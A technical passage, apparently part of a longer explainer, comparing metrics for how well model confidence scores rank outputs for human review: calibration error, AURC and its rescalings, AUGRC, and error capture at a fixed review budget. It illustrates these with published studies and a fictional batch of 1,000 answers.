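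| Source of confidence | Small network: ECE | Small network: excess-AURC | ResNet-18: ECE | ResNet-18: excess-AURC | WideResNet-50: ECE | WideResNet-50: excess-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
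| Deep ensemble | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

The small network gives the clearest test. Temperature scaling removed 94% of its calibration error but barely reduced the gap. The ensemble had more than twice the ECE of the temperature-scaled network, but its gap was 24% smaller. Self-adaptive training also had a smaller gap than temperature scaling, despite an ECE of 0.116. Choosing by ECE would therefore have selected temperature scaling, which had only the third-smallest gap of the four methods.

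On the two larger networks, the ensemble was best on both metrics, so choosing by ECE would have led to the right method. But an ensemble changes the predictions as well as the confidence, so it isn't a recalibration method, and it requires training and running five networks. Its lower ECE and smaller gap both come from averaging. Lowering ECE doesn't by itself narrow the gap, as the temperature-scaling row shows. In a small follow-up with Google's Gemma 3 language model on multiple-choice questions, Rabanser and Papernot again found that temperature scaling lowered ECE without narrowing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both.

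A stricter kind of calibration, called *multicalibration*, does improve the ranking. It requires confidence to match accuracy within a large collection of subgroups as well as overall. Score B fails this test because of the dose answers. If confidence matched accuracy in every group identifiable from the available information, no one could use that information to produce a better order. Gollakota and colleagues formalized this in 2025, showing that a second model can predict the first model's errors better than the first model's own confidence does only if multicalibration fails somewhere.

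Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage over plain and temperature-scaled confidence grew as the classifier trained, but it had hardly any advantage over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. A review team could run the same test on its own checked outputs. If a simple model that also uses an answer's topic, length or source predicts errors better than the confidence score does, the team can improve its review order.

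Some methods that improve calibration make confidence worse at separating correct outputs from wrong ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to this when many researchers assumed that calibrated confidence would also be better at exposing mistakes. The paper mainly covers methods that act during training. One of these, label smoothing, makes a network less confident by training it towards targets slightly below 100%. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, it lowered AUROC by between 6 and 9 percentage points on four kinds of network. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered it by 2 to 4 points. Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods often reduce overconfidence by bringing average confidence into line with accuracy, which can leave correct and wrong outputs with more similar confidence.

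The table also reports review precision, averaged as the review budget grows until it covers every error. Label smoothing lowered AUROC sharply on all four networks, but it lowered this average by 4.1 and 2.4 points on two of them and by only 0.5 and 0.2 on the other two. For those last two networks, much of the damage was probably among high-confidence outputs, which a team with a small review budget would not have checked anyway.

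### Studies in which calibration seems to help

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) appears to contradict this. The study tested models that use health records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. In selective prediction, the model handles the cases it is most certain about and passes the rest to clinicians. The main model, MedFuse, had an average ECE of only 2.08 percentage points, but when computed separately, its calibration error averaged 49.2 points for patients who had a condition and 8.9 points for patients who didn't.

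This error for patients with the condition, called the positive-class error, went along with worse selective performance in all three models that combined the two data sources. The study measures performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which shows how well the predicted probabilities separate patients with the condition from the others. Two conditions illustrate the pattern.

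| Condition | Share of patients | ECE | Positive-class error | AUPRC, all cases | AUPRC, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45% | 3.39 | 12.05 | 0.685 | 0.789 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 1.15 | 47.13 | 0.485 | 0.198 |

The condition with the lower ECE had far worse selective performance. Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that miscalibration on the rarer class is an early warning that selective prediction will fail.

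However, positive-class error doesn't measure calibration alone. Gastrointestinal bleeding, for example, affected 7% of the patients. A model that gave every patient a 7% chance of bleeding would be perfectly calibrated, but its positive-class error would be 93 points because it would give patients who were bleeding only a 7% chance of it. MedFuse's error for this condition was 89.6 points. The error is high whenever a condition is rare and the model detects it poorly, and both can hurt selective performance whether or not the probabilities are accurate.

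The outcome, selective AUPRC, also differs from error capture. It measures performance on the cases the model keeps, and it can fall even when clinicians receive most of the errors. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients have a condition and the model predicts that no patient has it, so it makes 70 errors. It sends its 100 most uncertain cases to clinicians, and these include 40 of the 70 errors. Error capture is 57%, compared with 10% for random selection. But only 30 of the remaining 900 patients have the condition. AUPRC for a random order equals the share of patients who have the condition, so this baseline falls from 0.07 to 0.033, and selective AUPRC may well fall with it.

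Lechuga López and colleagues also tried to fix MedFuse. Loss upweighting, which gives patients with rare conditions more weight during training, worked best. The table also includes group-aware priors, a training method meant to make a model more reliable across groups.

| Version of MedFuse | ECE | AUPRC, all cases | AUPRC, selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 0.449 | 0.396 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.97 | 0.449 | 0.398 |
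| Loss upweighting | 4.88 | 0.447 | 0.532 |
| Group-aware priors | 8.31 | 0.451 | 0.474 |

The two versions with the worst ECE had the best selective performance, while temperature scaling again improved ECE slightly and changed little else. Upweighting reduced positive-class error, so better calibration on the rarer class may explain the result, but it could equally well be that retraining changed the order of the cases. The paper's text describes the average gains from upweighting as small and rarely significant for single conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 0.396 to 0.532 in its table. This study gives no reason to choose a model by its overall ECE.

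*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that recalibration can improve a ranking. The task is to find wrong labels in training data. A detector trains a model on the data and gives each example a trust score, usually based on the probability that the model assigns to the example's label. People can then check the examples with the lowest scores, or a developer can discard them.

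Recalibration can reorder these examples even when the function is strictly increasing, because it is applied to the probability of a class rather than to the trust score. Suppose a spam filter gives two messages a 30% and a 40% chance of being spam. The first is labeled "spam", so its trust score is 0.3. The second is labeled "legitimate", so its trust score is 0.6. If the filter underestimates spam, recalibration might raise the two probabilities to 60% and 70%. The trust scores then become 0.6 and 0.3, which makes the second message the more suspicious one. Recalibrating the probability of one class can also reorder the confidence scores of any two-class filter.

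In tests on 19 datasets, detectors without recalibration tended to score examples from rare classes as less trustworthy because they were rare. After recalibration, discarding more of the data removed examples from rare and common classes at about the same rate. Classifiers trained on the remaining data had a lower test loss on 12 to 16 of the 19 datasets, depending on the detector and the recalibration method. On Amazon product reviews, for example, the loss fell from 0.58 to 0.34 with one detector, close to the 0.33 from training only on correctly labelled examples. Recalibration started to help with a few dozen examples.

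Test loss is still an indirect measure of how many errors are caught. A classifier may do better because the detector found more wrong labels or because the detector stopped discarding correct examples from rare classes. The second effect would save reviewers from checking some correct labels. Chibane and colleagues don't report how many wrong labels a person would find in a fixed number of reviews.

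### What accurate confidence values are good for

Calibration matters most when someone uses the confidence value itself. For example, with a threshold based on costs, reviewers got 450 answers that weren't worth checking because score A's values were inaccurate. Lechuga López and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where a model that isn't confident enough in its correct predictions adds to clinicians' workload.

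Accurate confidence values also help a team plan how many outputs to review. The expected number of errors in any group of outputs is the sum of (1 − confidence) over the group, which the team can calculate without checking any of them. Suppose the organisation wants to release no more than 25 errors from the fictional batch. With score B, the team correctly forecasts about 25 errors in bands 3 and 4 (300 × 0.067 + 500 × 0.01), so it needs to review only the 200 outputs in bands 1 and 2.

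The same calculation gives wrong results with score A. Its confidence values imply 175 errors in the batch, when there are 100. They also imply that the team must review 750 answers to reach the target, when about 583 would be enough. For the first 50 answers, they imply too few errors, 20 instead of the 40 that reviewers find. A manager who relied on these figures would ask for too many reviewers and underestimate how many errors the first few could catch.

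Even with perfect calibration, a workload forecast is somewhat uncertain. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a threshold chosen on a limited sample won't produce exactly the intended coverage. For a coverage of c and a sample of m outputs, the typical deviation is about √(c(1 − c)/m). If a team uses 1,000 outputs to find the threshold that sends 5% to review, the true share could easily be 4.3% or 5.7%.

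Finally, accurate confidence values help when several models or tasks share the same reviewers. This is the one common situation in which ordinary recalibration changes how many errors a fixed review budget catches. Suppose the columns for scores A and B describe two assistants, each with 1,000 answers and 100 errors, and one team can review 50 of the 2,000 answers.

| How the team divides its 50 reviews | Answers reviewed | Errors caught |
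|---|---|---|
| Lowest original confidence | 50 from assistant B (confidence 0.50) | 25 |
| Half for each assistant | 25 from A's band 1, 25 from B's band 1 | 32.5 (average) |
| Lowest confidence after separate recalibration | 50 from assistant A (confidence 0.20) | 40 |

Assistant A's worst answers have a confidence of 0.60 although only 20% are correct, so they come after B's answers at 0.50 in the review queue. Recalibrating each assistant separately moves them to the front, and the team catches 15 more errors. Neither assistant's AUROC would show the problem, because the 50 answers that moved were already ranked last among A's answers. Calibration matters even more if the team also weights the chance of an error by the harm it would do.

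Chibane and colleagues likewise say that calibration puts different models' confidence on similar scales, which they consider especially useful for detectors that combine several models. Their experiments don't isolate this benefit, since a detector that used only one model also improved. When several assistants share a review queue, each also needs its own calibration check, because one assistant's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence when ECE is computed on their pooled outputs.

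## What do risk-coverage curves and the areas under them measure?

Selective risk is the error rate among the outputs that go out without review. It changes with the number of outputs released, and a risk-coverage curve plots it for every possible number. To draw the curve, sort the test outputs from most to least confident, release the top share c, and divide the number of wrong outputs released by the total number released. Then repeat this for every c up to 100%, where nobody reviews anything and the selective risk is the ordinary error rate. For the fictional batch, the curves pass through these points:

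| Coverage | Answers reviewed | Errors released, score A | Selective risk, score A | Errors released, score B | Selective risk, score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 10.0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 95% | 50 | 60 | 6.3% | 75 | 7.9% |
| 80% | 200 | 50 | 6.25% | 25 | 3.1% |
| 50% | 500 | 30 | 6.0% | 5 | 1.0% |

Score A is better at 95% coverage, but at 80% its selective risk is twice that of score B. The curves cross at about 89% coverage. A team that can check up to 106 answers should therefore use score A, and a team that can check more should use score B. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that the area under the curve can't capture a crossing like this.

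A curve also shows which error targets a score cannot meet. Score A's curve is almost flat below 95% coverage and never drops below 6%. If the organisation wanted at most 5% of its released answers to be wrong, it could release about 85% of the batch with score B and none of it with score A. Real classifiers can have the same defect. Cattelan and Silva show the curve of EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate image classifier whose selective risk never fell below 5% and even rose at low coverage. After they changed how its confidence was computed from the logits, without retraining the network, it could answer 55.3% of the images with an error rate of 2%.

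### AURC and its two rescaled versions

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, condenses the curve into one number. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, define it as the average selective risk over all coverage levels:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Here Rₖ is the error rate among the k most confident outputs, and n is the number of outputs in the test set. A lower AURC is better. Score A's is 0.062 and score B's is 0.025.

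Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the selective risk to expect if coverage is drawn at random, with every level from 0 to 100% equally likely. In half of these draws, reviewers would have to check more than half of the batch. This is a strange way to judge a score for a team that always checks 50 answers out of 1,000. Because AURC averages over all coverage levels, score B can have a much lower AURC even though it catches 15 fewer errors in those 50 reviews.

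AURC also depends heavily on the system's accuracy. Even a random order has an AURC equal to the error rate r, so an easy task gives a lower figure than a hard one. Geifman and colleagues wanted a measure that allowed comparisons across problems, and they subtracted the AURC of a perfect order. In a perfect order, selective risk is 0 up to a coverage of 1 − r, and (c − (1 − r)) / c at any higher coverage c. The area under this curve is approximately

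AURC of a perfect order ≈ r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

In one example, a CIFAR-100 classifier was wrong on 29% of all images and on about 6% of the half it was most confident about. Its AURC would have been 0.048 even if its confidence scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. For the fictional batch, the AURC of such a perfect ranking is 0.005. Subtracting this from each score's AURC gives the excess-AURC (the averaged selective classification gap), which is 0.057 for score A and 0.019 for score B.

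Excess-AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, although many researchers took it to measure ranking alone. At an error rate of r, a random order has an excess-AURC of −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is 0.095 at an error rate of 10% and 0.179 at 20%, even though a random order is equally useless at both. Cattelan and Silva therefore divide the excess-AURC by that of a random order. The result, normalized AURC, is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one. It is 0.60 for score A and 0.21 for score B.

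Neither rescaling changes which of two scores looks better on the same outputs, because the error rate is the same for both, so they undergo the same subtraction and division.

### The case against AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC averages the wrong quantity. They set out five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

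- It should respond both to the system's accuracy and to how well confidence ranks the outputs.
- It should improve whenever one of these two improves and the other stays the same.
- It should measure ranking by how far the order is from the best one, as AUROC does.
- It should work with any confidence score.
- It should work with any measure of error, including ones that are not simply right or wrong.

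In their assessment, AURC fails the second and third requirements because of the weight it gives to a few confident errors. If the most confident output is wrong, R₁ is 100%, R₂ is at least 50% and R₃ at least 33%. More generally, an error in position t adds (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/n) / n to AURC. The table shows what a single error adds in a batch of 1,000, with the last column giving the figures for AUGRC, the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose.

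| Position of the error, from most confident | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00749 | 0.00100 |
| 10 | 0.00466 | 0.00099 |
| 100 | 0.00231 | 0.00090 |
| 500 | 0.00069 | 0.00050 |
| 951 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

In AURC, an error in the most confident output counts about eleven times as much as one in the middle of the confidence ranking. Errors among the least confident outputs, which a small review team would catch, hardly count. Score A has an AURC of 0.062, of which the 40 errors in band 1 contribute 0.001 and the 30 errors in band 4 contribute 0.051.

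This weighting can rank a useless review order above an excellent one. Suppose two new scores are applied to the fictional batch. The first ranks everything perfectly except for one wrong answer, which gets the highest confidence. The second gives 850 correct answers the highest confidence, followed by all 100 wrong ones and then the remaining 50 correct ones.

| Order | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC | Errors caught in 50 reviews |
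|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect except for one confident error | 0.990 | 0.0126 | 0.0059 | 50 |
| All errors just above the cutoff | 0.944 | 0.0106 | 0.0100 | 0 |

Fifty reviews catch as many errors as possible under the first order and none under the second, yet the second has the better AURC.

Traub and colleagues found a milder case in real data, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared DeepGamblers with Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers trains a classifier with an extra option to withhold its answer and derives confidence from how little it uses that option. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the combined prediction is. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking, but Monte Carlo dropout had the better AURC. A few errors caused this reversal. Only four of DeepGamblers' 446 mistakes were among the most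 confident 27% of its outputs, but each caused a visible spike in its curve. The images behind the most confident mistakes were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may also magnify errors in the test set.

### Generalized risk and AUGRC

Selective risk is the chance that an output is wrong *given that* it was released. Traub and colleagues consider this the right figure for a patient who has already received a released diagnosis. To judge a whole system, they prefer the chance that an output is wrong *and* released, which they call generalized risk:

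generalized risk = wrong outputs released / all outputs

Generalized risk differs from selective risk only in its denominator, which doesn't shrink as coverage falls. At 95% coverage, generalized risk is 6.0% with score A and 7.5% with score B. At any given coverage level, generalized risk equals selective risk times coverage, so both measures rank the scores the same way. The rankings can differ only when the measures are averaged over coverage levels.

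AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage, or in other words the share of errors that reviewers would miss, as a proportion of all outputs, averaged over every possible review budget. Traub and colleagues show that it depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect order, and the first is the cost of ranking errors. There is also a reading in terms of pairs. If someone draws two outputs at random, twice the AUGRC is the probability that both are wrong, or that one is wrong and has the higher confidence. (The paper gives this reading without the factor of two.)

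In the fictional batch, AUROC is 0.703 for score A and 0.860 for score B, and accuracy is 0.90:

score A: 0.297 × 0.90 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10² = 0.032

score B: 0.140 × 0.90 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10² = 0.018

A perfect order would have an AUGRC of 0.005 and a random one 0.050. AUGRC therefore handles the two extreme orders above correctly, but it still ranks score B ahead of score A. The curves cross under either definition of risk, and any average over all coverage levels mixes the budgets at which A is better with the much wider range at which B is better.

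The formula also implies that when two scores rank the same outputs, the one with the higher AUROC always has the lower AUGRC, because accuracy is the same for both. AUGRC therefore adds no information beyond AUROC when a team is choosing between scores for a single assistant. It becomes useful when the outputs differ too, for example when the team compares two assistants.

When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. The results were stable enough across 500 resampled versions of each test set that chance is an unlikely explanation.

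However, the rankings changed much more on some datasets than on others. In the appendix's rankings on the original test sets, one method rose from seventh to second place on BREEDS and another fell from fourth to ninth, while all 13 kept their places on CAMELYON, a set of tissue images. Some differences in AUGRC were also tiny. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ten of the 13 methods had AUGRCs between 0.00338 and 0.00355. A changed ranking shows only that the two metrics disagree. The benchmark includes no outside test, such as the number of errors caught within a budget, to show which metric is right.

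### Do confident errors deserve extra weight?

AURC always improves when an error swaps places with a correct output of lower confidence, or when an error becomes a correct output and nothing else changes. Traub and colleagues describe a case where AURC isn't monotonic, but this failure appears only if ranking quality is measured by AUROC, which gives equal weight to every pair of an error and a correct output. Anyone who thinks confident errors are worse than others can reject AUROC as the measure of ranking quality.

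In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) study software that detects malicious Android apps and refers uncertain cases to analysts. They call a confident error "silent" because it stays among the accepted predictions even when the operator tightens the threshold. Two systems with the same AUROC can have very different numbers of these errors. Herzog and colleagues chose excess-AURC over AUGRC as their main metric because it gives more weight to the low-coverage end of the curve. The choice made little difference in their data, as the two metrics ranked the methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

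Their argument is good where people trust the most confident outputs more than the rest, because an error near the top of the ranking then does more damage than one further down. For example, a doctor may read a result marked "99% certain" less critically than one marked "80%", or a company may plan to automate only its safest 20% of cases at first. But if every released answer looks the same to the user, a wrong answer ranked first does no more harm than the same wrong answer ranked 900th.

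AURC gives confident errors extra weight because it divides by the number of outputs released, which is very small at the top of the ranking. This weight isn't based on any estimate of harm, so even where confident errors deserve extra weight, it would be a coincidence if they deserved exactly this much. In a batch of 1,000, swapping a wrong answer in second place with a correct one in first raises AURC by 0.001. If the team reviews the 50 least confident outputs, the same swap across the review cutoff releases an error the team would have caught, but raises AURC by only about 0.000001. Each swap raises AUGRC by 0.000001.

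Later proposals extend these areas. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces error counts with a utility that gives each wrong answer its own penalty. Its UtilityAUC averages total utility as the system keeps more of its highest-scoring responses, with weights that fall linearly down the ranking, as in AUGRC. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) adapts AURC to systems that use two scores, one for likely mistakes and one for inputs unlike the training data. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and the metric uses the pair with the lowest risk. The paper describes the result as an optimistic bound, since an operator wouldn't know that pair in advance.

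### Estimating the areas from a test set

Implementations of AURC can return different numbers for the same data, and one reason is how they handle tied confidence values. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that an early implementation treated tied outputs as if they had an order, which added considerable noise. In another implementation, the risk dropped to zero below the lowest coverage that the confidence score could produce, which favoured scores with many ties at the highest confidence values.

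Score A shows how large the first effect can be. Its top band has 500 tied answers, 30 of them wrong. Its AURC is 0.146 if the data file lists the wrong answers first and 0.033 if it lists them last. The figure of 0.062 is the average over all possible orders within each band. *ShiftGuard* (2026) and Herzog and colleagues both average over ties this way. Averaging over ties is particularly important for language models that state their confidence in round numbers, such as those in Dai and Wang's study.

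Pooling predictions from different versions of a model can also change the AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trains and tests a classifier five times on different splits of the data, recalibrating each version with its own temperature. The paper warns that the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five AURCs, because the same confidence value doesn't mean the same thing in every version.

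Even with careful code, a test set gives only an estimate of the AURC that the system would have on unlimited data. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, work out what that underlying value is:

AURC = average of −ln(1 − G) × error

For each output, G is the share of all outputs with confidence no higher than its own, and the error is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if correct. The weight −ln(1 − G) is 0.69 for an output in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and grows without limit towards the top. A sample doesn't reveal G exactly, so the usual AURC formula implicitly estimates it from each output's position in the ranking. Zhou and colleagues prove that the formula is slightly biased in general but approaches the true value as the sample grows, with an error bound that shrinks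 roughly as √(ln n / n) for n outputs. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 outputs would reduce that bound by about 45%.

AURC gives the most weight to errors among the highest-confidence answers, and because those errors are few, their contribution is the least certain part of the estimate. If score B's band accuracies were the true ones, its AURC of 0.025 would have a standard deviation of about 0.004 across fresh batches of 1,000 answers, mostly because of the handful of errors in its top band. In a test set of 200 answers, a wrong answer ranked first adds 0.029, more than score B's entire AURC.

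Zhou and colleagues also tested SELE, a simpler formula that Franc and colleagues had introduced as a close approximation of AURC that is easier to optimize. On batches of 8 to 1,024 outputs from image and text datasets, SELE tended to underestimate the full test set's AURC, and doubling SELE tended to overestimate it. The usual formula came closer as the batches grew. SELE worked better as a training objective than as an estimate. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, training with SELE gave an AURC of 0.045, the same as training with their own estimate of AURC, while the standard cross-entropy loss gave 0.050.

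Checking the test outputs also takes people's time. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, asks how many outputs someone has to check before it is certain which of several candidates has the lowest AUGRC on a given test set. When the candidates are compared on accuracy, outputs on which they all agree need no checking, because on each one the candidates are either all right or all wrong. These outputs still matter for AUGRC, because candidates that give the same answers can rank them differently. If two scores rank a right answer and a wrong answer in opposite orders, the better score is the one that ranks the wrong answer lower, so someone has to find out which answer is wrong.

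Across 108 comparisons on nine datasets, checking only the outputs on which the candidates disagreed was always enough to compare their accuracy but never enough to compare their AUGRC. In 96 of the comparisons, Kuboyama could show before any labels were checked that checking 20% of the outputs would not be enough. Even someone who knew in advance which labels would be most informative would have needed 56–57% of the labels on average. Choosing between confidence scores for pretrained image classifiers took 68–91% of 10,000 labels, or 50–67% if a difference in AUGRC of up to 0.0005 didn't matter. These figures apply to identifying the better candidate on one particular test set with certainty. A team that accepts some risk of choosing wrongly can use a smaller sample.

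### What recent papers report

AURC is still widely used. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a popular summary of selective prediction and computes it with the same position weights as Zhou and colleagues. But many papers now also report results at particular points on the curve. *ShiftGuard* reports AURC together with selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, pairs a rescaled AURC with the coverage a system can reach without exceeding a target risk. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines excess-AURC with the average gap between the risk an operator requests and the risk the system achieves. It uses this gap instead of ECE because accuracy at the chosen operating points matters more in that setting than calibration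 over the whole scale.

These additions matter because a method with a good area can still do poorly at the coverage where it is used. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports an experiment in which this happened, and explains that a method that does best at coverages of 50–70% can have the better area and still be worse at 80%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) evaluates language models on scientific question answering along the whole curve. The six models differed only modestly in accuracy, while withholding the least confident answers substantially reduced the error rate at moderate coverage.

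Another option is to average over only part of the curve. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications in which some coverage levels are irrelevant. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) leaves out coverages below 30% when it computes AURC. In the fictional batch, score B still has the lower average selective risk from 30% to 100% coverage, at 0.031 against 0.063, because that range includes every budget up to 700 reviews. From 90% to 100% coverage, however, score A has the lower average, at 0.072 against 0.081.

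The prediction-rejection ratio has such a limit built in. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which tests whether language models' uncertainty reveals mistaken calls to software tools, reports it alongside normalized AURC. The ratio averages selective risk over budgets from zero up to k% of the outputs and compares the result with a random order, which gets 0, and a perfect one, which gets 1. The choice of k can decide the result:

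| Largest budget included | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of answers | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 10% of answers | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The paper on tool calls sets k at 50%. In the fictional batch, that would mean budgets of up to 500 reviews, but the team only has time for 50.

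## How is error capture at a fixed budget calculated, and how do the other metrics relate to it?

Error capture is the share of all wrong outputs that fall inside the reviewed set. When reviewers check 50 outputs, it is 40% with score A and 25% with score B. If the budget ends inside a group of tied outputs, the group's errors count in proportion to the share of the group that fits within the budget. Under this rule, capture with 80 reviews is 42% with score A and 35% with score B.

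Let m be the review budget as a share of all outputs, p the error rate, and R(m) the error capture at that budget. (R stands for recall, the usual name for error capture, and is unrelated to the Rₖ in the AURC formula.) These three numbers determine selective risk, review precision and accuracy after review at the same budget.

### Other metrics at the same budget

Out of N outputs, pN are wrong. Reviewers catch a share R(m) of them, so pN(1 − R(m)) errors go out among N(1 − m) released outputs. Dividing the first number by the second gives

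selective risk = p(1 − R(m)) / (1 − m)

For score A this is 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.95, or 6.3%, and for score B it is 0.10 × 0.75 / 0.95, or 7.9%. Gulati and Wunder prove the formula and point out that capture and selective risk are therefore not independent evidence, so a paper that reports an improvement in both at the same budget has reported the same result twice.

The formula also implies that when two scores rank the same outputs, the difference in their selective risk is the difference in their capture multiplied by p / (1 − m). In the fictional batch, capturing 15 percentage points more of the errors lowers selective risk by 1.6 points. The same gain in capture lowers selective risk more when errors are more common. In one of Gulati and Wunder's tests, with an error rate of 18%, an extra 10.7 points of capture lowered selective risk by 2.0 points. In another, with an error rate of 6%, an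 extra 22.5 points lowered it by only 1.4.

Review precision has the same numerator as capture, but reviewers' workload replaces the number of errors in the denominator. They check mN outputs and find pN × R(m) errors, so

review precision = pR(m) / m

This gives 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.05 = 80% for score A and 50% for score B.

If reviewers correct every error they see, the correct outputs after review are the ones that were right from the start plus the errors caught:

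accuracy after review = (1 − p) + pR(m) = original accuracy + m × review precision

The second version comes from Kivlichan and colleagues. It gives 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.940 for score A and 0.925 for score B. They add that the benefits of review precision grow with the budget, which is true if precision stays the same. But precision usually falls as the budget grows, because reviewers check the most suspicious outputs first. With score A, it drops from 80% at 50 reviews to 25% at 200, and the extra 150 reviews raise accuracy by only one percentage point.

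Accuracy after review is the better metric for comparing two assistants. Suppose a second assistant gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and 50 reviews catch 10 of those errors. Its capture is 20%, half of score A's capture on the first assistant. But 40 errors remain after review instead of 60, so its accuracy after review is 0.960 instead of 0.940. Capture compares confidence scores fairly only when they rank the same outputs.

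### The capture ceiling

Reviewers can't find more errors than the number of outputs they check, so capture can't exceed m/p, or 100% if the budget is larger than the error rate. In the fictional batch the maximum is 0.05 / 0.10 = 50%. Score A reaches 80% of that maximum, and score B reaches 50% of it.

These two figures are also the review precisions. At any budget below the error rate, review precision equals the share of the ceiling that a score reaches, because R(m) divided by m/p is pR(m)/m. Above the error rate, precision cannot exceed p/m, so even a perfect ordering would have a precision of 50% with 200 reviews.

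A low capture can therefore be an excellent result. In one of Gulati and Wunder's tests, 49% of the answers were wrong, so a 5% budget could catch at most about 10.2% of the errors, and the score caught 10.1%.

Researchers who use software to pick promising molecules for drug tests face the same problem. They often report the enrichment factor, R(m)/m, which compares the number of active molecules in the top share of the list with the number expected from a random selection. For the fictional batch, it is 8 with score A and 5 with score B. *Structure-Based Virtual Screening* gives its maximum as 1/p when the budget is below p and 1/m otherwise. *Prodrug-ML* lists the field's grades, in which a factor of 5 to 20 is "significant", 20 to 40 is "very high" and 40 or more is "extremely high". At a 5% budget the factor can't exceed 20, so only a list that finds every active molecule can be graded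 "very high", and none can be graded "extremely high". With an error rate of 10%, no score could get above 10. Fixed grades therefore make sense only for a stated budget and error rate.

### What AUROC, AUGRC and AURC average

The capture curve plots R(m) against m for every budget from 0 to 100%. Its average height is closely tied to AUROC.

To see why, take one wrong answer and let u be the share of outputs with lower confidence. Every budget larger than u catches it, so a share 1 − u of all budgets does. Mean capture is therefore one minus the average u of the wrong answers. Some of the outputs below a wrong answer are also wrong. Wrong outputs make up p of the batch, and on average half of them are below any given one, which contributes p/2. The rest are correct. Correct outputs make up 1 − p of the batch, and the average share of them below a wrong answer is 1 − AUROC, which contributes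 (1 − p)(1 − AUROC). Subtracting both from one gives

mean of R(m) over all budgets = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC

For score A, this is 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.7028 = 0.6825. Adding up the area under the capture curve band by band gives the same result: 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.85 = 0.6825. For score B, both methods give 0.824.

Gulati and Wunder prove this identity differently, by following the ROC curve as the budget grows. They also give the exact version for a finite batch of N outputs, where the average over every budget from 1 to N is larger by 1/(2N), or 0.0005 for 1,000 outputs.

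Other fields have long used this relation. In a search for drugs against stomach cancer, *A desirability-based multi objective approach for the virtual screening discovery* calculates the "area under the accumulation curve" as one minus the average relative rank of the active molecules and converts it to AUROC with the same formula. In credit scoring, the capture curve is called the cumulative accuracy profile. It shows the share of defaulting borrowers found among those with the worst ratings. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* describes the standard summary, the accuracy ratio, which is the area between the curve and the diagonal divided by the same area for a perfect rating system. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) proves that this ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when scores are continuous. *The Gini-Bayes Connection* (2026) confirms this on an example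 with tied ratings, where the area under the curve is 0.6815 and AUROC is 0.7197. The accuracy ratio is 0.41 for score A and 0.72 for score B.

AUGRC follows in one step. Generalized risk is the share of all outputs that are wrong and go out unreviewed, which at budget m is p(1 − R(m)). Averaging over all budgets gives

AUGRC = p × (1 − mean of R(m))

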